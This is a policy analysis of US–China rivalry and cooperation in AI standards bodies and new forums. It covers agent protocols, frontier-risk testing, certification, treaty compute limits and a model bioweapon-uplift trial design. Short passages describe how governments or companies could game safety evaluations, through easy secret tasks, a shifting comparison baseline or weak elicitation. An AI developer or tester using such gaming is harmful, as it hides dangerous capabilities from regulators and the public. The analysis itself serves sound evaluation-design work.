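Those who see a drive for control put more weight on China's intentions. Wong and Fedasiuk argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026) that the spread of Chinese rules and standards would make it easier for Chinese companies to export AI and would raise costs for American ones. Exovera reports that a centre overseen by China's Ministry of State Security helped lead work on ISO/IEC standards for testing quantum encryption equipment, and that iFlytek led SC 42's first Chinese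 technical report. The iFlytek project was approved five months before BIS listed the company.

These links deserve scrutiny, but Exovera found almost nothing about what the organisations had argued for. The encryption project also had co-editors from Britain, Singapore and Luxembourg, who could see the drafts and object. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to take a more active part in international work on AI rather than withdraw, so even a hostile reading of Chinese policy can lead to more American engineers in the same committees.

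### Political aims, technical arguments

AI standards work is political, although its technical language limits what politics can achieve. Both governments treat standards as high politics. Their leaders have declared standards a national priority, China rewards its experts for holding posts in standards bodies and submitting proposals, and the United States has told an agency to seek dominance. *Global rivalry over leadership in ICT standardization* describes a long commercial contest that is becoming more geopolitical, a description that fits AI as well as telecommunications.

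Inside ISO and IEC, however, a government cannot easily use money or determination to get the wording it wants into a standard. It needs votes from dozens of national bodies that do not share its aims, and they have to give technical reasons if they vote no. China has gained influence in SC 42 mainly by volunteering people for jobs that other countries could have taken. The public record contains no case of Beijing or Washington forcing a technically inferior text through the committee, but this is less reassuring than it would be for a more open body, because SC 42 keeps its drafts and comments private.

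Rivalry between governments has had a clearer effect on who takes part than on the wording of standards. American export controls kept some engineers silent, and the EU took votes away from foreign companies. Rivalry has also affected the choice of subjects, as with New IP. The wording of SC 42's standards seems to have stayed mostly technical because the committee has usually chosen subjects on which the two governments can accept losing.

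Tests of what AI models say would be much harder to keep technical. Wong and Fedasiuk describe a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank that checks how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty. In 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, partly to see how often they repeated Communist Party narratives. American and Chinese engineers could agree on how many questions to ask a model about Taiwan and how to calculate its score, but no improvement to the test method would get them to agree on which answers are correct.

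## How AI standards work moves to other forums

A government or company that expects to lose an argument in SC 42, or to wait years for a result, can take the subject to another organisation. Political scientists call this forum shopping. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes four ways to do it: move an issue to a different body, quit a body, found a new one, or work in several at once so that they compete. A government may do this to gain influence, or to quiet critics at home by sending the issue to a body with no power to act.

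Powerful states are usually best at moving an issue to another forum. When the UN Conference on Trade and Development tried to take up intellectual property, developed countries pushed the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and later to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Weaker parties sometimes succeed too. Campaigners against landmines left a slow UN forum and got their ban through the Ottawa Treaty.

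### When leaving pays

In the earlier contest between an American draft A and a Chinese draft B, China gets 3 if both countries adopt its draft, 2 if both adopt the American one, and 1 if each keeps its own. If China expects to win in SC 42 with probability p, staying is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. This is at least 2, so China has no reason to leave for a forum without Americans, where it would get only 1.

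If thirty other countries join that forum and adopt the Chinese draft, its value rises to 2.5, and China does better to leave whenever p is below one half. The same arithmetic applies to the United States and a forum of its allies. Whether the two rivals stay in the same forum therefore depends partly on how many third countries each can recruit. A credible threat to leave can also win concessions, so forum shopping can influence a text even if nobody leaves.

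Moving standards work to another forum doesn't always separate the United States and China. The United States belongs to the ITU, so it could object when Huawei took its "New IP" redesign of the internet there. But Just Security's *China's Dystopian New IP Plan Shows Need for Renewed US Commitment* traces the idea to an ITU focus group that Huawei dominated, and partly blames earlier American neglect of the ITU. The Internet Governance Project's *About That Chinese Reinvention of the Internet* (2020) argues that the alarm was exaggerated, because Huawei had presented a forward-looking white paper, not a standard.

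### The main alternatives

| Forum | Who takes part | Pace | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | Governments, with companies | Some texts pass after a month without comments | Both |
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Individual engineers | No fixed deadline | Engineers from both |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Companies and other organisations | New versions without national ballots | Companies from both |
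| World Digital Technology Academy | Mostly company experts | Texts in 2024 and 2025 | Experts from both |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Governments | No known technical output | China only |
| Network of government AI institutes | Ten institutes | First guidance two years after its founding | United States only |

The ITU has the widest membership, and its AI work now includes testing. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a July summit in Geneva where a workshop built on the benchmarking work of ITU-T's Study Group 21. At the same summit, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese government research institute, started an initiative for organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate AI models.

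The ITU also launched a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from American companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. The commission is unlikely to write standards, because its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

The World Digital Technology Academy, a nonprofit, is much smaller. It published the two generative AI security standards that Nvidia and Ant employees helped write in 2024, and its 2025 standard for large language models also had American and Chinese contributors. Its experts can work faster because they don't need the agreement of dozens of national bodies, but that also gives regulators less reason to rely on the result. An employee's contribution to a standard is also weak evidence that the employer uses it.

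Chinese companies and agencies follow several of these forums at once. At a meeting in Beijing in April 2026, Huawei reported on SC 42, CAICT on the ITU and Alibaba on the IETF's agent work, with officials from three ministries and agencies present, according to SESEC. Such coordination would help China notice early that a subject was moving to another forum and choose the forum where a proposal had the best chance.

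### Forums with one rival missing

The United States and its partners set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that it was absent from the start.

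The network completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. Results are hard to compare because two testers who allow the same model different amounts of computing per answer can get different scores. The guidance builds on a NIST document, which gave American ideas an early advantage. Chinese evaluators can read and follow the published text, but they had no say when the institutes agreed on it.

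Membership might not make the two countries equal partners. In 2025 the main job of China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, was to represent the country in international discussions. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the association did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself.

China has meanwhile founded an organisation without the United States. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan signed, but Lingua Sinica's *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) notes that no major Western economy did. Eight more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 30 and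 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to 37.

Some participants in the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise dismissed WAICO as an "optics exercise" with few African members. The claim about African membership looks wrong, since Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) counts ten African countries, about a third of the founders.

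Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the organisation's proposed design with fourteen other AI governance bodies and agreements. They gave each one a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles, then calculated:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2.0 and the EU's AI Act −2.0. WAICO also did not require new members to pass a test of shared values, as many Western-led groups do. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, consider WAICO a case of "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states create a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones.

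The formula exaggerates the contrast by treating safety and development as opposites, when the Chinese action plan behind WAICO lists both among its principles. The fifteen cases also leave out ISO and IEC, so the comparison provides little evidence about standards. The foreign ministry's summary of the agreement describes WAICO's purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance, and does not mention writing standards. WAICO could still affect SC 42 if its members jointly adopted Chinese texts, because they would then be the third countries that make leaving worthwhile.

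Chinese scholars blame fragmentation on competition between the great powers. Yao et al. (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, argue that export controls, technology alliances and diverging standards make cooperation harder, especially for smaller countries. They also cite a declaration in which the leaders of the BRICS countries, including China, rejected duplicate AI governance bodies and called for the UN to have the central role. WAICO is hard to reconcile with that declaration because it is a separate organisation, though its defenders can reply that it follows the UN Charter and that the UN Secretary-General attended the signing.

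### Who is writing the protocols for AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools and other agents. They need protocols, or shared rules for exchanging messages. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a business trip, then tells it to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The agent may already have passed the job to a travel company's agent, which is dealing separately with the hotel and the airline. The first agent then has to pass on the change, and the travel company's agent has to cancel the hotel without affecting the flight.

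Engineers from Alibaba and the American company Cisco presented this example together at an IETF meeting in Vienna on 23 July 2026. The IETF writes many of the internet's basic protocols, and anyone can join its discussions. The engineers argued that HTTP, the protocol behind the web, is a poor fit because it handles each request separately. They proposed a new layer that would keep track of a whole task as it passes between systems.

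Companies already use two agent protocols that began in the United States. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Google created Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents pass work to each other. The Linux Foundation, an American nonprofit for open-source projects, now hosts both.

| Work | Where | Who is involved | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
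| MCP | Linux Foundation | Began at Anthropic; Alibaba is deploying it | In use |
| A2A | Linux Foundation | Began at Google | In use |
| Proposed session layer | IETF | Staff of Alibaba, China Mobile, Cisco, Huawei and Nokia | No working group yet in July |

MCP is closer than most SC 42 texts to being an agreement that both sides use, because a large Chinese company is building on an American design. No national body had to approve MCP. Chinese companies are also joining the organisations around these protocols. In October 2026 Ant joined the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), a Linux Foundation project that had gained more than 300 members in under a year.

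The IETF's work on agents has also brought the two countries' engineers together. In March 2026 the IETF held a session in Shenzhen to survey what other organisations were doing (Internet Society, *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*). Four days before the Vienna meeting, employees of China Mobile, Alibaba Cloud and Cisco submitted a joint proposal, *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* (Zahed, Yao and colleagues, 2026). The draft has no official standing, because anyone can submit one.

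The Vienna session was meant to decide whether to start a working group. The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record several non-binding votes by show of hands. Participants agreed by 158 to 30 that the IETF was the right place for the work and supported a working group by 154 to 51, but they rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38. One warning sign was that only 42 people said they would implement the result, compared with 137 who said they would write or review drafts.

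The minutes don't break these votes down by country, and the recorded arguments were about engineering. One participant pointed out that the next version of MCP would stop tracking sessions, just as the IETF group was proposing a layer to track them. Another asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild working systems on top of an IETF design. A2A already attaches an identifier to tasks that serve the same goal.

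The texts may still converge. Someone from the MCP project proposed a change to the draft charter, and Brian Trammell suggested that the IETF could define what such an identifier means and let A2A and others use it. Several speakers wanted a much smaller project, in which the IETF would only fill gaps between the existing protocols.

So far, the main division is between open-source projects that have users and a standards proposal that has none, and both countries have companies on each side. Speakers at the Brookings dialogue thought the United States and China might split over agent standards, which would be worse. The two countries could still split for reasons outside the IETF, since either government could require its agencies to buy products that follow a domestic protocol.

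Export controls are also less of an obstacle in the IETF than in a closed working group, because the IETF publishes its drafts, minutes and mailing lists.

### Are more forums better?

Separate forums can produce contradictory rules. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged hydrofluorocarbon use because these gases did not damage the ozone layer, but they are also potent greenhouse gases, which climate negotiators wanted to reduce. As Cihon and colleagues explain, governments took decades to resolve the conflict.

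AI companies already have trouble knowing which rules to follow. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* refers to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. Experts' time is also limited, so an engineer who spends a week on ITU benchmarks has less time for SC 42's. Small countries can't afford to send people to every forum, which matters for US–China cooperation because third countries often supply the editors whose drafts both Americans and Chinese can accept.

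Supporters of a looser system reply that rivals with several meeting places are less likely to lose contact altogether. Suppose both countries take part in three forums, and each forum has a 20 percent chance of losing one of the countries in a crisis. If the risks are independent, the chance that this happens in all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. But the risks are probably not independent, because a new American sanctions law or a Chinese order not to attend could affect all three forums at once.

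Separate forums can also bring in governments that would refuse a broader agreement. Cihon and colleagues cite the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, which won non-binding commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. By the same logic, China and the United States might cooperate on standards for agent messages in the IETF even if they would never join one organisation for all of AI.

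The reply is convincing for forums that engineers and companies run, since people from both countries attend them, but much weaker for the new bodies that governments have created. WAICO and the institutes' network each give one country and its partners a place to meet, but the United States and China don't meet in either. Some participants in the Brookings dialogue feared that WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing technology supply chains, would encourage governments to think of AI in terms of two blocs.

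The division also affects which subjects the two countries discuss together. The IETF's draft charter left out the behavioural security of agents, which annoyed at least one participant in Vienna. Under that charter, American and Chinese engineers would work together on how agents exchange messages, but not on whether they behave safely. The institutes' network has made testing agents a priority for its next guidance, which its members will write without China.

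## Whether standards work can carry catastrophic AI risk

International standards supply very little of what an AI company needs if it suspects that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company needs a definition of that dangerous capability, a test for it, a threshold above which results are too dangerous, safeguards that apply above the threshold, and a way to report incidents.

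| What the company needs | International standards in late 2026 | Work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of dangerous capabilities | In draft at most: the outline for TS 25568 mentions weapons and loss of control | Developers' safety frameworks |
| Tests | General methods in draft; none known for a particular dangerous capability | Developers and government institutes |
| Thresholds | Absent | Developers' frameworks, which differ |
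| Required safeguards | General ones published; none known for a particular dangerous capability | Developers' frameworks |
| Incident reporting | No common format known | Chinese regulations and an OECD proposal |

ISO/IEC 42001 and TS 8200 cover safeguards in general terms, but neither specifies what a company must do if its model turns out to have dangerous capabilities in virology.

SC 42 has made some progress on testing. At its plenary in Singapore in April 2026, delegates considered ISO/IEC 42119-8, a Singaporean proposal on how to benchmark generative AI and how to red-team it (try to provoke harmful behaviour). More than 35 national bodies took part, including the American and Chinese ones (IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026)). The draft's editor, James Gealy, works for SaferAI, a French nonprofit that models AI risks. He also leads a preliminary SC 42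 project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). So a committee in which both countries vote is now considering the subject. But a preliminary project commits nobody to a standard, and countries can agree on how to run tests without agreeing on which capabilities to test for or which results are too dangerous.

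*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The frameworks name specific risks, set capability thresholds and specify when the company must test. But according to the paper, they often leave out how the company defines risk, why it chose a threshold, and how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Risk management standards have settled vocabulary for these matters, so each kind of document could fill gaps in the other.

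Differences between the frameworks also make it hard to compare developers or add up the total risk they create. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* addresses this problem. A standard that covers only finished models might come too late. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing risk management work before the final training run, when it is less burdensome.

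Chinese experts support the general approach. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led report with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, covers risks whose consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. For these it recommends tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment and thresholds that developers set in advance. Its contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the British national standards body. The report does not represent any government's position, and it is much harder to agree on where to set a threshold than on the need for one.

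Incident reporting is weak in most countries. The World Internet Conference used public information to assess 24 countries and found that about two thirds had fairly stable arrangements for setting standards, while fewer than 30 percent had them for reporting incidents and near misses. The OECD proposed a common reporting format in February 2025. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, so China may have useful experience.

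### Ten doublings in one project

The models that a standard covers can change enormously over the 36 months that SC 42 allows for a project. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, track this change in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They measure a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On tasks that mostly involve software, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

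doublings in one project = 36 ÷ 3.6 = 10

growth in task length = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

In November 2026 the best public models reached about 27 hours. The table shows how that figure would change during projects of different lengths if the trend continued, assuming 2,000 working hours per year.

| Length of project | Growth in task length | Horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 1,024 times | About 14 years of work |
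| 24 months | About 100 times | About 16 months of work |
| 18 months | 32 times | About 5 months of work |
| 12 months | About 10 times | About 7 weeks of work |
| 6 months | About 3 times | About 2 weeks of work |

The doubling time looks fairly reliable as a description of the past. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and it moved by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in the human times could still change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10 percent change in the doubling time would put growth over 36 months between about 550-fold and 2,200-fold.

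Nobody knows whether the trend will last another three years. Progress on software tasks may also not carry over to virology, and a model that can handle tasks a thousand times longer is not necessarily a thousand times more dangerous. But the difficulty for standards does not depend on the exact figure. If progress slowed to half its present speed, the task horizon would still grow 32-fold during a single standards project.

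Some parts of a standard would age much faster than others. Suppose SC 42 began drafting a standard today with a fixed set of hacking exercises, and the best current model could solve half of them. New models might solve them all long before publication, which would make the test useless for separating dangerous models from very dangerous ones. A rule requiring testers to add harder exercises until the model fails some would still work, as would a definition based on the outcome, such as "enables an untrained person to do what previously took a specialist".

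SC 42 also has faster options than a full standard. It can write a technical specification itself, or use a procedure that lets an outside organisation write one and submit it to ISO and IEC for approval. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and concluded that these procedures were still slow compared with AI development. The faster procedures also involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for a company to get the text it wants.

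Roberts and Ziosi therefore recommend that standards bodies keep to well-established problems and leave the newest technical details to more agile organisations. Their case study was fairness in language models, but their point about consensus applies at least as strongly to dangerous capabilities, where the science of testing is immature. Under this division of labour, an ISO/IEC standard would set the testing procedure, and another organisation would keep the test itself up to date.

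This solution has a political weakness, because whoever maintains the test decides in practice what the standard requires. American companies would probably not accept a Chinese ministry's institute as the maintainer, and Chinese companies would have similar doubts about NIST. SC 42 would need a maintainer that both countries trusted, or two maintainers whose tests gave comparable results.

### What rivals can safely share

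Joint work on safety can give a rival something dangerous. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, whose researchers come mostly from Western universities and policy institutes, judges possible projects by four risks:

- the work could advance the most capable AI everywhere, including its harmful abilities;
- it could help the rival catch up or get ahead;
- it could expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks;
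- it could give a partner an opportunity to do damage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

The researchers applied these criteria to four areas of technical work.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about hardware or security; a partner hides a flaw in the checking system | Less challenging |
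| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States bend the process to their own interests | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to build harmful systems | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Testing a model's hacking ability | Testers reveal secrets or ways to improve a model | More challenging |

The researchers based the ranking on reasoned judgement and did not test it against the results of real collaborations. They also did not recommend avoiding the two harder areas altogether.

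The ranking is only partly encouraging for standards bodies. Writing a standard counts as work on protocols, which mostly codifies what both sides already know. But a standard on catastrophic risk would have to cover evaluations, and a good evaluation depends on "elicitation", the techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model. For example, telling a model to think step by step once raised performance on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A standard that described the best elicitation techniques could therefore help a rival build better models, but leaving them out would let a careless tester report that a dangerous model was harmless.

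The best approach is to publish some parts of the work and withhold others. Encryption is a partial precedent, since countries have worked together through ISO on security requirements for cryptographic equipment while maintaining their own secure implementations. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests a similar approach to protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. American and Chinese experts could agree on how well a company must protect its weights without revealing how any company does it. They could also test the monitoring systems around a model, which seems less risky than testing the model itself.

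The Open Skies Treaty is another precedent. It let member countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others would see. An AI test could work similarly if it revealed only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold.

RAND argues that secrecy could matter even if it preserves a lead of only a few months, though it accepts that there is some truth in the objection that skilled Chinese researchers will probably discover most American techniques anyway. At METR's rate, six months is between one and two doublings. RAND also places discussion of "red lines", or capability thresholds, among the less risky nontechnical subjects, so secrecy is harder to blame for their absence from international standards. A more likely reason is that nobody yet knows how to set them well.

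### Where the frontier developers are

The companies that build the most capable models have much of the expertise on dangerous capabilities, but several of them have taken little part in standards bodies. Experts told Roberts and Ziosi that companies such as OpenAI were "largely absent" from the process. These companies had no tradition of taking part and little incentive to start, since chatbots don't need SC 42's standards to work.

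Late joiners are also at a disadvantage. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which is five doublings at METR's rate. Established technology companies, by contrast, have large standards teams and can place experts on several national committees at once. SC 42 therefore gets plenty of input from industry, though not necessarily from the people who test the most capable models.

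American developers have since become more active, mainly at home. In September 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, commented on NIST's outline for a standard on testing AI. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) drew on member companies' expertise and pointed out that biological and cyber risks need different kinds of testing.

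A larger step followed in June 2026, when an American committee, INCITS, invited experts to help write a standard on the risks unique to frontier AI. The project covers advanced cyber and biological threats, from identifying a risk to managing it (ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)). The Frontier Model Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, publicly backed the project. INCITS is closer than SC 42 to starting on the standard that the company in the opening example needs, but its project is at an early stage and is for an American standard.

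Chinese developers are more involved in SC 42 than American ones. An engineer at Alibaba, which builds some of China's leading models, leads the project on generative AI risks. No one from OpenAI or Anthropic is publicly known to have a comparable role, but ISO does not publish attendance lists for its working groups, so their employees may take part unnoticed.

This could lead to the same contest between two drafts that Krasner described in telecommunications. If INCITS finishes first and the American delegation brings the text to SC 42, Chinese experts will face a document that American companies already use. China could do the same with its national standard. The more hopeful possibility is that the American project trains developers in standards work who then join SC 42. Developers responded once NIST had a text to comment on, which suggests that they will take part when a government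 they care about is likely to use the result.

### What a certificate could show

A voluntary standard gives no one the right to inspect a company, so an auditor comes only if the company wants a certificate or if a law, customer or insurer requires one. Even then, the auditor could establish much less than a rival government would want to know.

| An auditor could check that | An auditor could not establish that |
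|---|---|
| The company set its threshold before testing | The threshold is low enough |
| It ran the required tests and kept the results | The tests revealed everything the model can do |
| A named manager can stop a release | That manager would do so under commercial pressure |
| The company restricts access to the model's weights | No spy has copied them |
| It followed the procedure for every model it disclosed | It has no secret model |

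The UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested many frontier models, has acknowledged that evaluations cannot provide confident assurance that a system is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives two reasons: small changes to a question's wording can change a model's score, and nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm. A certificate for a particular model may also soon lose its value, because companies keep updating their models. Experts interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi thought it might be better to certify the organisation. That certificate would stay useful for longer, but it would reveal even less about any one model.

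Auditors would also need enough access to the models. An auditor who can only type questions into a model sees what an ordinary user sees, and some of the more revealing tests require access to its weights. Researchers whose work Scholefield and colleagues review want government auditors with security clearance to test for the most serious risks. Neither country's cleared officials would get that kind of access to the best models of the other country's companies. Each government would have to test its own companies and persuade the other to accept the results.

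Certificates could still help with mutual restraint, which requires each side to be able to detect when the other breaks a promise. A common format for records would show what a company claims to have done, and a false written claim is easier to expose than a vague assurance. Researchers are also working on technical ways to confirm claims, such as how much computing power a company used or which data it trained a model on, without revealing much else. These methods are at an early stage. Until they improve, a certificate would be useful evidence about a cooperative company but very weak evidence about a government that wanted to cheat.

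### Letting safety institutes write the standards

Government AI safety institutes test frontier models, so some researchers want them to play a larger role in drafting standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups of countries on how quickly they could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept their work, and how much expertise they would have.

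| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States, the EU and nine partner countries | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with those partners | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42's members | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

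The table assigns thresholds, which international standards lack, to the group that excludes China, because countries with similar values agree more easily. This may make it hard for SC 42 to handle catastrophic risk. That group could later submit its text to SC 42, but China might well reject a limit it had no part in choosing. A limit that only American and allied companies observe would not protect anyone from an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

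The scores are rough judgements from 2024. Since then, the institutes' network has issued guidance without China, and the American institute has become CAISI. China's official counterpart does not appear to test frontier models itself, so CAISI might have to look for a technical partner such as CAICT.

Sending institute staff to SC 42 would be a smaller change and easier to arrange. An institute has no vote of its own there, but it can advise its national body, and its staff can join working groups as nominated experts. Roberts and Ziosi found that links between standards bodies and the institutes appeared weak. If CAISI and China each sent a specialist in biological testing, the committee would gain expertise it lacks without a new organisation or a summit. The two specialists would still have to decide what they could safely tell each other.

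### A treaty that refers to standards

Treaties have the legal force that standards lack. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits of a developer's models, security and management if it trained a model using more than a set amount of computing. An international network of safety institutes could pause the work if the risk was unacceptable. China would have to join the existing network for this arrangement to constrain both it and the United States.

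Most such proposals use training compute as a first filter, because it is easier to measure than danger and tends to rise with a model's abilities. The limits in the review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations for a whole training run, a ten-thousandfold difference. Governments would have to settle on a limit politically.

Standards bodies could help define how to count the computation used to train a model. Suppose a treaty set the limit at 10²⁵ operations, and a company used 8 × 10²⁴ in its main training run and another 4 × 10²⁴ to refine the model afterwards. The main run alone is under the limit, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ exceeds it. Experts disagree about whether to include the refinement, so two honest governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. An agreed counting rule would prevent that dispute and reveal almost nothing of military value, which makes it a good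 candidate for SC 42.

Robert Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation certify whole countries instead of companies. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. That would give the United States and China a strong commercial reason to comply, but also a reason to fight over the wording of the standard, since the country that lost the argument could lose access to markets.

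A treaty would also have to specify which edition of a standard it referred to. If it named a fixed edition, the rules would soon be out of date; some researchers want computing limits revised as often as every couple of months. If it referred to whatever edition was current, SC 42 could change the legal duties of the United States or China by a two-thirds vote, over that country's objection. Neither government is likely to accept this, so the treaty's members would probably insist on approving each new edition themselves, which would bring diplomatic delays and politics back into the technical work.

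Sceptics think any treaty is unrealistic in the near future because the major powers are rivals and ratification is slow. They would rather strengthen the loose collection of existing institutions, including standards bodies. Their case is reasonable for the next few years, but it doesn't solve the problem of enforcement. If a voluntary standard required developers to hold back a profitable model, the companies most willing to take risks would be the first to ignore it.

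### A test for help with biological weapons

A model that can answer difficult biology questions can't necessarily help an amateur make a weapon. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that failing a test of such questions is good evidence that a model is safe, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is dangerous. He suggests that a randomised trial with people who have no specialist training would be more convincing.

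Researchers could run such a trial safely with a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Suppose they randomly divide 200 volunteers into two equal groups, one with access to the internet and the other with access to both the internet and the model. If 8 people in the first group and 20 in the second complete the task, the model has raised the success rate by 12 percentage points.

A standard would have to specify how to read that result. With groups of this size, chance alone creates a good deal of uncertainty:

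margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100) ≈ 9.5 percentage points

The true effect could plausibly lie between about 2.5 and 21.5 points. If the threshold were 10 points, a cautious rule based on the top of that range would require safeguards, while a lenient rule based on the bottom would not. The two countries could run identical trials and reach opposite decisions unless the standard specified in advance which rule to use.

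The choice of comparison group matters just as much. Developers describe the choice of baseline as an open question in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). If the first group could also use last year's models, perhaps 17 of its members would succeed instead of 8. The new model would then add only 3 points and pass easily. A company could release a series of models this way, each slightly more helpful than the last, until the total danger far exceeded what the threshold was meant to allow.

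SC 42 could publish some parts of such a test, but others would have to stay secret.

| Part of the test | Could a standard include it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How to recruit and divide the volunteers | Yes | This is ordinary trial method |
| What the comparison group may use | Yes | Results are not comparable without it |
| The statistical rule and the threshold | Yes | They contain no knowledge of weapons |
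| How testers draw out the model's abilities | In outline | Details could improve a rival's models |
| Which steps in making a weapon are hardest | No | Attackers could use the list as a guide |
| The tasks and the marking key | No | They could reveal dangerous knowledge, and developers could train models on them |
| Full results for a named model | No | They could show attackers which model to use |

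The publishable parts of a testing method are useful because they would let a laboratory in Shanghai and another in Maryland design trials and count successes in the same way, and apply the same threshold, even though each used its own secret tasks. To check that they were following the method equally well, both could first run a harmless practice test on the same public model and compare their scores.

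The practice test would not show that the two sets of secret tasks were equally difficult. A government that wanted its companies to pass could choose tasks the model could not help with. Researchers have built early versions of secure testing environments that keep test data private, and a more mature version might let one country run its tasks on the other's model without revealing the tasks or the model. Until then, each government would have to trust that the other's test was hard enough.

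## How standards work connects to the US–China leaders' dialogue on AI

The American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI once, in 2024, and then held none for more than two years, while SC 42 kept meeting about every six months. Their presidents reopened the subject in May 2026. The two governments have since agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, but standards experts have had no visible part in it.

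### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, and the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese one. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's industry ministry and internet regulator were among the supporting agencies. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about restrictions on AI chips. The two sides issued no joint statement and started no joint project.

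China wanted AI rules and standards to rest on broad consensus, with the United Nations at the centre. According to Geopolitechs, Washington seemed wary of the terms "rules" and "standards" and preferred to talk about building "global consensus".

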